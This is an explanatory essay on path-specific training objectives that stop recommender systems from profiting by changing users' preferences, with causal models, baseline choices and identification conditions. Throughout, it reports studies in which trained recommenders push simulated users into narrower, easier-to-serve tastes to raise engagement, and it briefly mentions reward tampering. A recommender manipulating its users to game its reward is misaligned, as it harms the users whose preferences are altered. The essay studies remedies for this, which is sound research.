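# Identifying and estimating path-specific effects when the uninfluenced user is never observed

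## Why a training objective needs the reward of a user who was not influenced

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and its developers usually train it to raise some measure of engagement, such as clicks. What people click on depends on their preferences, and what they see can change those preferences. A recommender can therefore get more clicks either by serving the tastes its users already have or by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to serve. Several researchers have proposed training objectives that reward only clicks gained the first way. These objectives use path-specific effects, a concept from causal inference. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on an outcome that travels only along chosen causal paths. To compute such a reward, a developer has to know how much a user would have clicked if the system had not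 changed that user's preferences, and no log or experiment records that.

### How a recommender gains by changing its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises when its predictions improve, but also when its users become easier to predict. The paper uses a toy task to test when learning algorithms exploit the second way of raising the score. A predictor guesses two random numbers with mean zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round and lowers later errors. Plain gradient descent did not exploit this effect. With population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners in a group with copies of the best, the learners could exploit it at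 high rates, even though the error measure was the same.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose less randomly in some regions of preference space than in others. They trained one recommender by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards whatever earns the most reward over many steps, and another on immediate engagement alone. The long-horizon recommender drove the simulated users into one region and collected 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Judged by the users' initial preferences, however, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Carroll and colleagues chose the environment to show the incentive to shift preferences, and they add that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

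Chat assistants raise a related worry because developers train them against preference models, which score a response by how well people would like it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested one such model and found that it sometimes scored a response that could disempower the user, such as an unqualified verdict on a value judgement the user had delegated, above available responses without that potential. The model had no strong preference of that kind, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

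Leaving preferences out of the reward does not stop a system from changing them. A click count has no term for preferences, but a user's clicks depend on them, and today's recommendation can alter those preferences before tomorrow's clicks. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still perform well by its own metric as long as the user stayed engaged. Writing preferences into the reward is hardly better, since someone would then have to decide which preferences users ought to have.

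### One recommendation as a causal model

Take a single item that the system shows today, and the clicks that follow tomorrow. The item can affect those clicks by changing the user's preferences or by changing whether the user comes back at all:

```
A (item shown today) --> Z (preferences tomorrow)  --> R (clicks tomorrow)
A (item shown today) --> S (user returns tomorrow) --> R (clicks tomorrow)
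```

A structural causal model turns a graph like this into equations. Each variable is a fixed function of the variables with arrows into it, plus a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out:

```
Z = f_Z(A, e_Z)
S = f_S(A, e_S)
R = f_R(Z, S, e_R)
```

The system's policy sets the value of A. Once every noise term has a value, the equations describe one user on one day, and any "what if" question about that user has a definite answer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same example, with posts, a user's opinion and clicks, and assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. That assumption fails if, say, an impressionable temperament makes some people both quicker to change their tastes and quicker to come back.

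An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the rule that produced A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The value a variable takes under an intervention is its potential outcome. Z(a) is the preferences this user would have after seeing item a, and R(a) is the number of clicks they would make. An experimenter who shows items at random can learn how R(a) is distributed across users, but never what the same user would have done after each of two different items.

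A nested counterfactual goes a step further and takes one variable from one hypothetical world and another variable from a different one. Let a₀ be some default item. Then R(a, Z(a₀)) is the number of clicks from a user who returns or stays away as item a would have led him or her to do, but who has the preferences that a₀ would have produced. The calculation needs two passes through the equations with the same noise values. The first pass sets A to a₀ and keeps only the resulting preferences. The second sets A to a, throws away the preferences that a would produce, and puts the stored ones in their place:

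```
R(a, Z(a₀)) = f_R( f_Z(a₀, e_Z), f_S(a, e_S), e_R )
```

If a and a₀ are the same item, this is just R(a).

### Delicate state and the control incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides a system's environment into two parts. Delicate state, here the user's preferences (Z), is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Robust state is everything else, here whether the user returns (S), and the system may influence it. The division reflects a judgement that it is fair to win a user's loyalty through good service but not to try to change the user's tastes.

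Designers may be unable or unwilling to write a reward for a state for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views, or there may be one that designers cannot be trusted to write down. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if the state were a market price. The state may be the reward mechanism itself, so an agent that had altered it would no longer face the penalty for doing so. Designers may also want to divide roles, as when a judge applies the law and ignores the politics. Farquhar and colleagues concede that deciding which states count as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

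An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the decision cannot change who falls ill.

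The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and ask what its expected reward would be if the variable X alone behaved as though the agent had taken some other decision d. A control incentive over X exists if, for every optimal policy, this substitution can change the expected reward:

```
E[ U(X(d)) | what the agent observed ]  ≠  E[ U | what the agent observed ]
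```

Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph permits a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the agent's total reward, U. The recommender graph contains the paths A → Z → R and A → S → R, so the system may have control incentives over the user's preferences (Z) and the user's return (S). When such a path exists, some choice of functions creates the incentive, but the graph does not show how strong it is.

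Researchers still use this test on reinforcement-learning agents. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents to optimise one step at a time, applies it to show that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent under the proposed training has none beyond its current step. A control incentive differs from an intention, although the two share graphical criteria. A control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

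### Paying for one path and not the other

If the trouble lies in the path through preferences, one remedy is to pay the system only for what it achieves by other paths. The tool for this comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001. Choose which arrows of the graph to keep. In every equation, an input that arrives along a kept arrow takes the value it has under the new action, and an input that arrives along a cut arrow takes the value it would have had under a reference action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of switching from the reference action to the new one in these rewritten equations. With g for the kept arrows, e for the noise values and a₀ for the reference action:

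```
SE_g(a, a₀; R, e) = TE(a, a₀; R, e), computed in the rewritten model
```

The total effect (TE) is the outcome under a minus the outcome under a₀. In the recommender graph, if we cut only the arrow from A to Z, the effect along the remaining paths is R(a, Z(a₀)) − R(a₀).

Pearl's construction also covers longer chains. Suppose X affects V, X and V both affect W, and V and W both affect Y. To isolate the effect along X → V → W → Y, we must give V its new value where it affects W and its reference value where it affects Y. A variable that needs both values is called a recanting witness, and it can make the effect impossible to determine however much data we have.

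The reference value must be specific to each user. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug appears to help this patient if the aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but it does nothing if the patient takes as much aspirin as they would without the drug, which is none. Similarly, a recommender's designer can assign every user the same prescribed preferences, or assign each user the preferences they would have had without the recommender's influence. The second option describes the uninfluenced user, and it requires knowledge about individuals that the first does not.

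Farquhar and colleagues turn the effect into a training target. Their path-specific objective for an action a is its path-specific effect on the return (the reward summed over time), relative to a default action, with the paths through delicate state cut. Later actions come from the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. They prove that, apart from an added constant, the objective equals

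```
the return under action a, with Z set to the values it would have taken under a₀
```

The constant is the expected return under the default action. It is the same for every candidate a, so it does not affect which action maximizes the objective. In the one-step graph, the objective is R(a, Z(a₀)). The default, or baseline, therefore defines "uninfluenced", and it may be an action, a policy or a rule for how preferences evolve.

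Now suppose that item a would make a user's tastes narrow and predictable. Under a plain click reward, R(a) includes the gain from this. Under the path-specific objective, the click equation uses Z(a₀), which is the same whatever the system shows, so a is rewarded for bringing the user back but not for changing their tastes. This removes the arrow from A to Z, so no directed path runs from the action through preferences to the reward, and by the graphical test there is no control incentive over preferences. The result holds only if the substituted preferences do not depend on the action, even indirectly. Everitt and colleagues had already noted this requirement when they suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained preference model. They warned that the predictions must be about the original user and must not include changes of opinion caused by earlier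 posts.

A system without an incentive to change preferences also has no incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument or new evidence. Other proposals limit the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far and how fast a system may move a person's expected preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. This aim is different, but it depends on the same comparison with a user who is never observed.

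The objective changes only the equations used for scoring, so the real user still sees item a and their preferences still change in response. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that is the most interesting to a user, given their present view of the world, and that also happens to radicalise. A system rewarded only for interest would show it, even with no incentive to radicalise anyone. For this reason they add a third condition, stability, which means that unmotivated influence on the delicate state is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves under pressure from many directions. But one bad case is enough to refute stability, and they know of no way to prove it. In their own simulation, preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations. This is a serious limit on the approach, because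 a designer could compute the objective perfectly and still run a system that changes people for the worse.

### Identification and estimation

Defining the objective does not guarantee that it can be computed. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from a finite sample. The average of R(a) across users is identified, so it only needs to be estimated. We can show item a to randomly chosen users and average their clicks, and the estimate improves as the number of users grows.

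The average of R(a, Z(a₀)) poses a different problem because, as Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) point out in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, nobody can observe such an outcome when the two actions differ. A trial that randomly assigned users to see a₀ or a would not determine this average, even if the experimenter could see everyone's preferences. The a₀ group would show how many users keep an interest in local news, and the a group would show how many return the next day, but neither would show whether these are the same people. On a site full of local news, the average is high if they are mostly the same people, because those who return would find plenty to click on, and low if few users are in both categories. Both possibilities fit the trial's results equally well, so adding more users would not distinguish them.

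Assuming that the noise terms are independent would resolve this. Whether a user keeps the interest under a₀ would then be unrelated to whether the user returns under a, and the average could be calculated from the trial data. But Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can verify an assumption linking a person's responses in two incompatible worlds. Farquhar and colleagues report that even with independent noise, experiments do not identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

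Four gaps separate the path-specific objective from the data that a developer holds. First, no user experiences both a and a₀, so the two arguments of R(a, Z(a₀)) are never observed for the same person. Second, logs record what users saw and chose, but not their preferences. Third, the logged users had already been exposed to earlier recommenders. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that once a system keeps learning from its own users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Fourth, a simulator that stands in for the missing user may have the wrong form, and more data of the same kind does not remove that error.

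## Choosing the baseline that defines the uninfluenced user

The objective R(a, Z(a₀)) depends on a baseline action a₀ that the recommender did not take, and the designer has to specify that action. "The preferences this user would have if the system had never influenced them" is not specific enough. Suppose a news app stops choosing posts for one reader. She might see the newest posts first, see a random selection, search for stories herself, or leave for a rival app with its own recommender. Her tastes a month later would probably differ between these cases, and the word "uninfluenced" does not specify which one is meant. It also does not specify when the influence stops, whether on the day she joined or this morning. The structural equations determine a value for any default the designer chooses, but until the designer chooses one, there is no quantity to identify or estimate.

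### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to supply the missing preferences. In the formulas below, t is the moment of decision, s_t and z_t are the user's robust state and preferences at that moment, z̄ is the value that replaces the user's preferences n steps later, and ~ means "drawn from".

```
policy baseline:   z̄ ~ p_π₀( Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t )
state baseline:    z̄ ~ q( Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t )
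fixed state:       z̄ = z_t
```

A policy baseline names a complete policy, π₀, that the designer trusts, and asks how preferences would develop if π₀ chose every item from now on. The probability of ending up with given preferences adds up all the histories that lead there:

```
p_π₀(z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t) =
  Σ  Π_{i=0..n−1}  p(z_{t+i+1}, s_{t+i+1} | z_{t+i}, s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) · π₀(a_{t+i} | z_{t+i}, s_{t+i})
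```

The designer knows the second factor because they wrote π₀. The first factor describes how real users respond to each item, and nobody knows it exactly. Farquhar and colleagues call this approach the most principled of the three options and recommend it where the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. π₀ has to choose every item, because if it chose only today's item and the trained recommender chose the rest, the "uninfluenced" preferences a month later would mostly result from the recommender's choices.

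A policy baseline can fail even with a perfect simulator, because π₀ may itself change users' preferences in undesirable ways. Suppose π₀ shows the most popular posts, and reading them makes people fond of celebrity gossip. The hypothetical user then likes gossip, so the objective rewards the recommender for showing gossip to a real user who may not want it.

With a state baseline, the designer specifies a rule, q, for how preferences usually develop, instead of a default policy. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues used the rule that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. A state baseline needs no model of how users respond to individual items, and it suits a delicate state whose usual development is well known. No such rule is available for political opinions or taste in music. A rule fitted to logs would describe how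 preferences develop under the recommender that produced the logs, so that recommender's policy would become part of the baseline without anyone having chosen it.

The fixed state holds preferences at a recorded value. It needs only a measurement, and it suits preferences that would hardly have changed without influence. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. A fixed state becomes less believable over longer periods. When a reader was thirty, a recommender could still be rewarded for matching the tastes she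 had at sixteen.

All three formulas start from z_t, the preferences at the moment of decision, so they describe a user who is uninfluenced from now on. A designer can instead start from the preferences recorded when the user arrived, as Farquhar and colleagues did for the fixed state in their recommender simulation. If the ice-cream agent makes a random move one time in ten, it may push the person into the river by accident. With z_t as the baseline, the next decision starts from a person in the river, and the agent now takes the short path deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since the agent adapts to a change that it did not plan. But a recommender that works this way starts each day from the tastes it left the user with the day before, so its score never includes the small accidental changes that build up over a year. Starting from the day of arrival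 avoids this, but the hypothetical user then drifts further and further from the real one, and the recommender is rewarded for serving the hypothetical user.

### Two conditions on the substituted preferences

The substituted preferences must not depend on the action, even indirectly, and it is easy to break this requirement by accident. Suppose a designer updates the baseline every evening according to whether the user came back. Today's item affects whether she comes back, her return affects the substituted preferences, and those preferences affect the reward. The recommender could again gain by steering preferences, this time the substituted ones. For the same reason, the multi-step objective of Farquhar and colleagues cuts both the arrows from actions to preferences and the arrows from the robust state to preferences.

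The substituted preferences must also not depend on the policy being trained. Standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy assume that the reward for a given action in a given state stays fixed during training. If the baseline is the current policy, every update changes the baseline, and so changes the reward for actions whose effects on users have stayed the same. This does not necessarily give the recommender a control incentive, but the standard proofs no longer apply.

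### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues interpret several older proposals as choices of baseline. Many of these concern reward tampering, where the delicate state is the mechanism that computes the reward. For example, *counterfactual reward functions* use a policy baseline, scoring an agent with the reward function that would have existed if another policy had been running. This proposal assumes that the reward function's state cannot directly affect the rest of the environment. The assumption is hard to apply to recommenders, because users' tastes affect whether they return.

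Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring recommenders with a separate preference model. This model is a fixed state because the designer trains it once and then freezes it, so it gradually goes out of date.

*Decoupled approval*, proposed by Uesato and colleagues, gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, with both actions drawn from the same policy. Here it is a policy baseline in which π₀ is the policy being trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses preferences that develop under the trained policy, but those preferences result from the agent's own action. Drawing a separate sample removes this dependence on the action, so decoupled approval meets the first condition. It does not meet the second, and its convergence needs a separate argument.

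Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves a population of recommenders between groups of users at every step, so that a recommender is not immediately returned to the users it has just changed. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a restricted policy baseline with two defects. The recommenders return to the same groups after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the control incentive without removing it. The groups also drift apart over time, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the same user at each new decision. Context swapping also does not supply an uninfluenced user, because the preferences each recommender encounters were shaped by the other recommenders, which are all learning to get the same clicks.

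### Natural preference shifts

In the 2022 simulation work described earlier, Carroll and colleagues define the ideal baseline for preferences as a user who can access and process all content and has full control over how their own preferences develop. This user would not be limited to the short, selective list that a recommender normally shows. No such user exists, so they substituted a baseline they could compute, a user who receives random recommendations. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. In the terms used above, this is a policy baseline in which π₀ is a random recommender.

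With a random feed, as in the ideal, no policy selects items to achieve a goal. But the random feed lacks the ideal's other features, because the user still sees only a small sample of what is available and has no more control over that sample than before.

A random feed is therefore an exposure too. In the simulation, users adjust their preferences towards whatever they expect to be easy to satisfy, and the items they see, including random ones, affect what they expect the supply of content to be. Under the random recommender, their preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards the region of preference space opposite the one the trained recommenders pushed them into. The designer also has to decide what to randomise over. If a site publishes nine sports stories for every science story, drawing stories at random gives the reader mostly sport, while drawing topics at random gives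 her equal amounts of both, so these two baselines could produce different "uninfluenced" readers.

Carroll and colleagues also considered using a user's initial preferences as the baseline, which they call a very crude choice. People routinely change their preferences, and this baseline would flag every change, including any that the user would have made anyway. A path-specific objective gives the system no incentive to preserve its users' preferences, but Carroll and colleagues penalised distance from the baseline. A system that blindly minimised distance from users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences unchanged.

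They measured distance by asking how much the items that a user chose under the recommender would have been worth to the same user with baseline preferences. This differs from R(a, Z(a₀)), which counts the clicks that a user with baseline preferences would have made. The training objective then combined three quantities, with equal weights in the experiments:

```
maximise   value of the chosen items under current preferences
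         + value of the chosen items under initial preferences
         + value of the chosen items under natural preferences
```

The choice between initial and natural preferences as the baseline did not change the conclusion in this environment, although Carroll and colleagues had built it so that long-horizon training would shift preferences strongly. By natural preferences, the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored −1.09 and the short-sighted one 2.01, the same order as by initial preferences. With the combined objective, the long-horizon recommender scored 4.57 by natural preferences and 6.21 by initial ones, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The combined objective is also a hedge between several ideas of value. Its first term still rewards engagement from changed preferences, so it reduces the incentive to manipulate users without removing it.

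### When a person's preferences disagree

A baseline determines which preferences to substitute, but not whether the system ought to be judged by them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that this second question may have no formal answer. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In their *dynamic-reward* version, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

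```
best for θ:              a policy that maximises  E[ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]
normatively ambiguous:   no single policy is best for every θ the person could reach
```

In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown them at −100, and would not want it even if he became a believer. Influenced Bob rates it at 100 and always wants it, so no policy is best by both standards.

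Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, much as a recommender trained on clicks does. The first exposure lowers the total by 100, the second raises it by 100, and from the third onwards the total is positive. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time. If natural Bob gives the ratings instead, the best policy is to leave him alone, and most people would probably agree. But this result depends on Bob's initial preferences. If he is already a believer when the designer records them, the best policy is to show him more, and the system would pull him back whenever he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. It is a practical problem for recommenders because the users in the logs have already been exposed to earlier recommenders.

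Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which refer to initial preferences or to how things would go under inaction, a policy of always taking some default action. The objective based on natural shifts is the closest to a path-specific objective, and they list Farquhar and colleagues' work as an example of it:

```
maximise  E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]
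```

The table below gives the best policy under each of the four in three of their examples. In one, Derek wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. In the clickbait example, clickbait pleases a reader at first and then destroys her trust in the recommendations.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences score every step | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry | Show clickbait |
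| Preferences under inaction score every step | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry | Show clickbait |
| Current preferences score each step, but must develop exactly as under inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news |
| Every reachable set of preferences must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news |

Derek's case shows how a system can change someone's preferences even when it evaluates outcomes only by the original ones. Ambitious Derek rates a life of poetry highly, so the system encourages him to live it, and he becomes someone who rates that life at −10 per step. The system has no control incentive over his preferences, which change as a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive for influence whenever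 every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. A path-specific objective can remove the control incentive but leave this broader one in place.

The first two objectives have a related weakness in the clickbait example. They score every piece of clickbait as a reader who still trusts the recommendations would, so her later disillusionment never reduces the reward. Cutting the path through preferences removes the incentive to manipulate them, but also the penalty for damaging them. The other two objectives avoid both problems by being very cautious. They lead to inaction in all three examples, which in the clickbait case means showing ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues chose that default because a feed ranked by users' votes might serve such content, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

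The baseline's starting point also matters. If the system replans at every step from Bob's current preferences, the natural-shifts objective leads it to leave natural Bob alone but show influenced Bob more conspiracy theories. Inaction would restore influenced Bob's natural preferences, but only from the next step, so the current step is always scored using his influenced preferences. The system shows him the material, he remains a believer, and the same calculation repeats.

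An objective cannot reliably find the right preferences from the structure of the problem alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana does not want the nudge, but energised Diana is glad of it. The states, transitions and rewards are identical to Bob's, so any rule that looks only at this formal structure must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would side with natural Bob and with energised Diana.

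One could reply that a fuller description would distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice. Path-specific objectives add one piece of information, the label "delicate". A designer could distinguish the two cases by calling Bob's beliefs delicate and Diana's energy robust. This is a fair but limited answer to the objection, and accepting it means conceding the main point, because the label is itself an ethical judgement by the designer.

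### What a written specification must state

Two teams could both promise to ignore gains from changing users and still compute different quantities. To make the promise definite, a specification has to fix five things. For a news feed, it might read:

```
Action:              the ten posts at the top of today's feed
Baseline:            ten posts drawn at random from the past day's posts, every day
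                     from today, starting from the user's current preferences
Horizon:             30 days
Delicate variables:  the user's interest in each of 50 topics
Arrows cut:          posts shown -> interests;  return visits -> interests
```

The action has to be something the system controls, defined at the level the designer wants to score. A set of ten posts and a single post are different actions, and a default for one does not determine a default for the other. The baseline entry has to include the starting point, for the reasons Bob's case shows, and specify what any random draw is taken from.

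The horizon sets how long the two versions of the user have to diverge. After one day, the user may have almost the same interests whether the feed was random or trained. After thirty days, the difference may be large, but the simulated preferences also depend on thirty rounds of guesses about how the user would respond.

The choice of delicate variables determines what the objective protects. If they include interest in politics but not political opinion, the recommender can still score higher on the objective by moving a reader from one party to another without changing her interest in politics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting into variables.

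The arrows need their own entry because a list of delicate variables does not show which paths the designer has cut. In the example, a post can change a reader's interests directly, and also indirectly by bringing her back to read more often. If the specification cut only the direct arrow, the recommender could still earn clicks by changing her interests through the indirect path.

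## Testing whether the effect is identified

Once a designer has fixed the action, the baseline and the arrows to cut, the path-specific objective has a definite value in any population of users. But two populations can differ in this value and still give identical results in every experiment. Whether this can happen depends on the causal graph and on what the designer assumes about the noise terms. The designer can do much of the check for this from the graph alone, before collecting any data.

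### One step

In the one-step graph, with the arrow from A to Z cut, the objective for item a is the average of R(a, Z(a₀)). We can begin by grouping users according to the preferences they would have had under the default item:

```
E[ R(a, Z(a₀)) ]  =  Σ_z  E[ R(a, z) | Z(a₀) = z ] · P( Z(a₀) = z )
```

Here R(a, z) is the number of times a user would click if we showed them item a and set their preferences to z. This line requires no assumption about users, because an overall average is always a weighted average of group averages.

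An experimenter can get the weights from a trial by showing a₀ to randomly chosen users and recording their preferences, but cannot get the group averages this way, because nobody knows which of the users who saw a would have had preferences z under a₀. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that an experimenter would have to test the same people under both conditions.

To go further, we have to assume that the two quantities in the group average are unrelated:

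```
cross-world independence:   R(a, z) is independent of Z(a₀), for every z
```

This is called cross-world independence because R(a, z) belongs to a world where the user saw a, and Z(a₀) belongs to a world where the same user saw a₀. If it holds, knowing a user's preferences under a₀ tells us nothing about R(a, z), so we can drop the condition:

```
E[ R(a, Z(a₀)) ]  =  Σ_z  E[ R(a, z) ] · P( Z(a₀) = z )                 <- cross-world independence
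                  =  Σ_z  E[ R | A = a, Z = z ] · P( Z = z | A = a₀ )   <- randomised A, no confounding
```

The last line contains only averages that a randomised trial records. It is a special case of what Steen and Vansteelandt call Pearl's mediation formula. It averages the clicks of users who saw a within each kind of preference, then weights each average by how common that preference is among users who saw a₀.

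The second of the two marked steps assumes that users who saw a and ended up with preferences z click as often as users in general would if they saw a and had preferences z. An experimenter who could set preferences directly could test this assumption, but the first step has no such test.

The earlier local-news example shows how much the objective depends on the first step. Suppose that 60% of users would return after seeing a, that 50% would keep an interest in local news under a₀, and that a user clicks once if both are true. Under cross-world independence, the objective is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Without it, the objective could be anywhere from 0.1, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 0.5, if everyone who would keep the interest would also return.

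### The dispute over cross-world independence

Many designers assume cross-world independence without noticing. Consider the equations for the two quantities:

```
Z(a₀)    =  f_Z( a₀, e_Z )
R(a, z)  =  f_R( z, f_S(a, e_S), e_R )
```

Z(a₀) depends on the noise term e_Z, and R(a, z) depends on e_S and e_R. If the noise terms are independent, then so are Z(a₀) and R(a, z), whichever items we choose. A structural causal model with independent noise, the kind that Pearl uses, therefore implies cross-world independence. Steen and Vansteelandt call such models *multiple worlds models*, and say that the habit of drawing causal graphs as structural equations has long hidden this implication from practitioners.

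The alternative is a *single world model*, which assumes independence only between responses that could occur together under one set of interventions. James Robins introduced the main example in 1986. Both kinds of model can use the same graph and give the same predictions for every experiment on its variables, but they differ on nested counterfactuals. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, note that data may identify a mediated effect under one causal model but not under another, and that an effect may remain unidentified even when the investigator controls the treatment.

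Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, examine the disagreement using an imaginary trial of giving up smoking. Smoking can raise blood pressure, and both can cause a heart attack. An investigator wants to know how much smoking would affect heart attacks if its effect on blood pressure were blocked. The trial data determine the answer under Pearl's model, provided the graph leaves out no common causes, but not under a single world model.

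Robins and Richardson constructed a process that satisfies the single world assumptions but violates the cross-world ones. An investigator who assumed Pearl's model would calculate a wrong answer even with unlimited data. The model would still correctly predict the result of every experiment on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks, so no experiment on those variables could reveal the mistake.

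The main objection to cross-world independence is that no experiment could test it. On a strict view, which Robins and Richardson associate with positivism and Karl Popper, a theory that makes predictions no experiment could refute is not scientific. They do not fully endorse this view, and they point out that the contrast with ordinary causal claims is less sharp than it seems. The experiments that would test an ordinary claim may be unethical or impossible. Even when someone can run them, the results apply to the original population only if the experimental population is comparable to it. And we have to assume that the intervention changed only what it was supposed to change, which is also untestable.

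A philosophical argument also supports Pearl's model. If a person's responses on two different variables are related, something must cause both, and that common cause belongs in the graph. Once the graph includes every common cause, the remaining noise terms are independent. This is a reasonable rule for drawing graphs, but it is hard to follow. A recommender's graph would have to include everything that makes a person both slow to lose an interest and quick to return, such as free time, age or a long commute. Steen and Vansteelandt think that analysts can rarely rule out unmeasured common causes of the mediator and the outcome, and that the assumption of independent noise is therefore almost guaranteed to fail.

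Pearl has also replied to the objection with a scenario in which the disputed effect equals the result of a feasible randomised experiment. Robins and Richardson showed that this experiment intervenes on variables that were not in the original graph. The scenario therefore adds a claim about how the treatment works that someone has to defend in each new case. Robins and Richardson also describe a modified scenario in which the required intervention is much less believable.

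An A/B test shows different versions of a recommender to random groups of users. It can confirm that 60% of users return after seeing a and that half keep their interest under a₀, but it can't confirm that the objective is 0.3 rather than 0.1. A developer who reports 0.3 is assuming something about how different traits occur together in the same person.

### The recanting witness criterion

Suppose the designer accepts independent noise. For the one-step graph, this is enough. For longer chains, it may not be, because an independence assumption about *different* variables does not determine how *one* variable would behave in two worlds. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the exact graphical condition. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of the following:

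```
a path from the action to W on which every arrow is kept
a path from W to the outcome on which every arrow is kept
a path from W to the outcome that includes a cut arrow
```

As described earlier, such a variable would need two values at once, like a witness who changes their story.

Avin and colleagues proved that if a graph contains a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment on the observed variables do not determine the path-specific effect. They also proved that if the graph contains no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, those results do determine it. Both theorems are about models that do not restrict the form of the equations. In a linear model, for example, the data can identify the effect despite a witness.

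Their main example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Every variable except headache affects survival directly:

```
AZT --> survival
AZT --> pneumonia --> survival
AZT --> pneumonia --> antibiotics --> survival
AZT --> headache --> painkillers --> survival
```

Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if painkillers affected survival as they would have without AZT. The researcher cuts the arrow from painkillers to survival. Headache affects survival only through painkillers, so neither variable has a remaining path to survival. There is therefore no recanting witness, and experiments can identify the effect.

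If the researcher asks the same question about antibiotics, the effect is no longer identified. Pneumonia affects survival both directly, along a path that is kept, and through antibiotics, along a path that is cut. It has to be at its AZT level for the first path and at its no-AZT level for the second, so it is a recanting witness. The two questions sound almost the same, which is a good reason to check the graph.

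We can see the difference by moving the cuts upstream. If we have cut every arrow leaving a variable, we can restore them and cut the arrows entering it instead without changing the effect. In the painkiller case, we can move the cut from "painkillers → survival" to "headache → painkillers", and then to "AZT → headache". The only cut arrow now leaves the action, AZT, so the calculation can give each variable a single value. Headache takes the value it would have without AZT, and pneumonia takes the value it would have with AZT.

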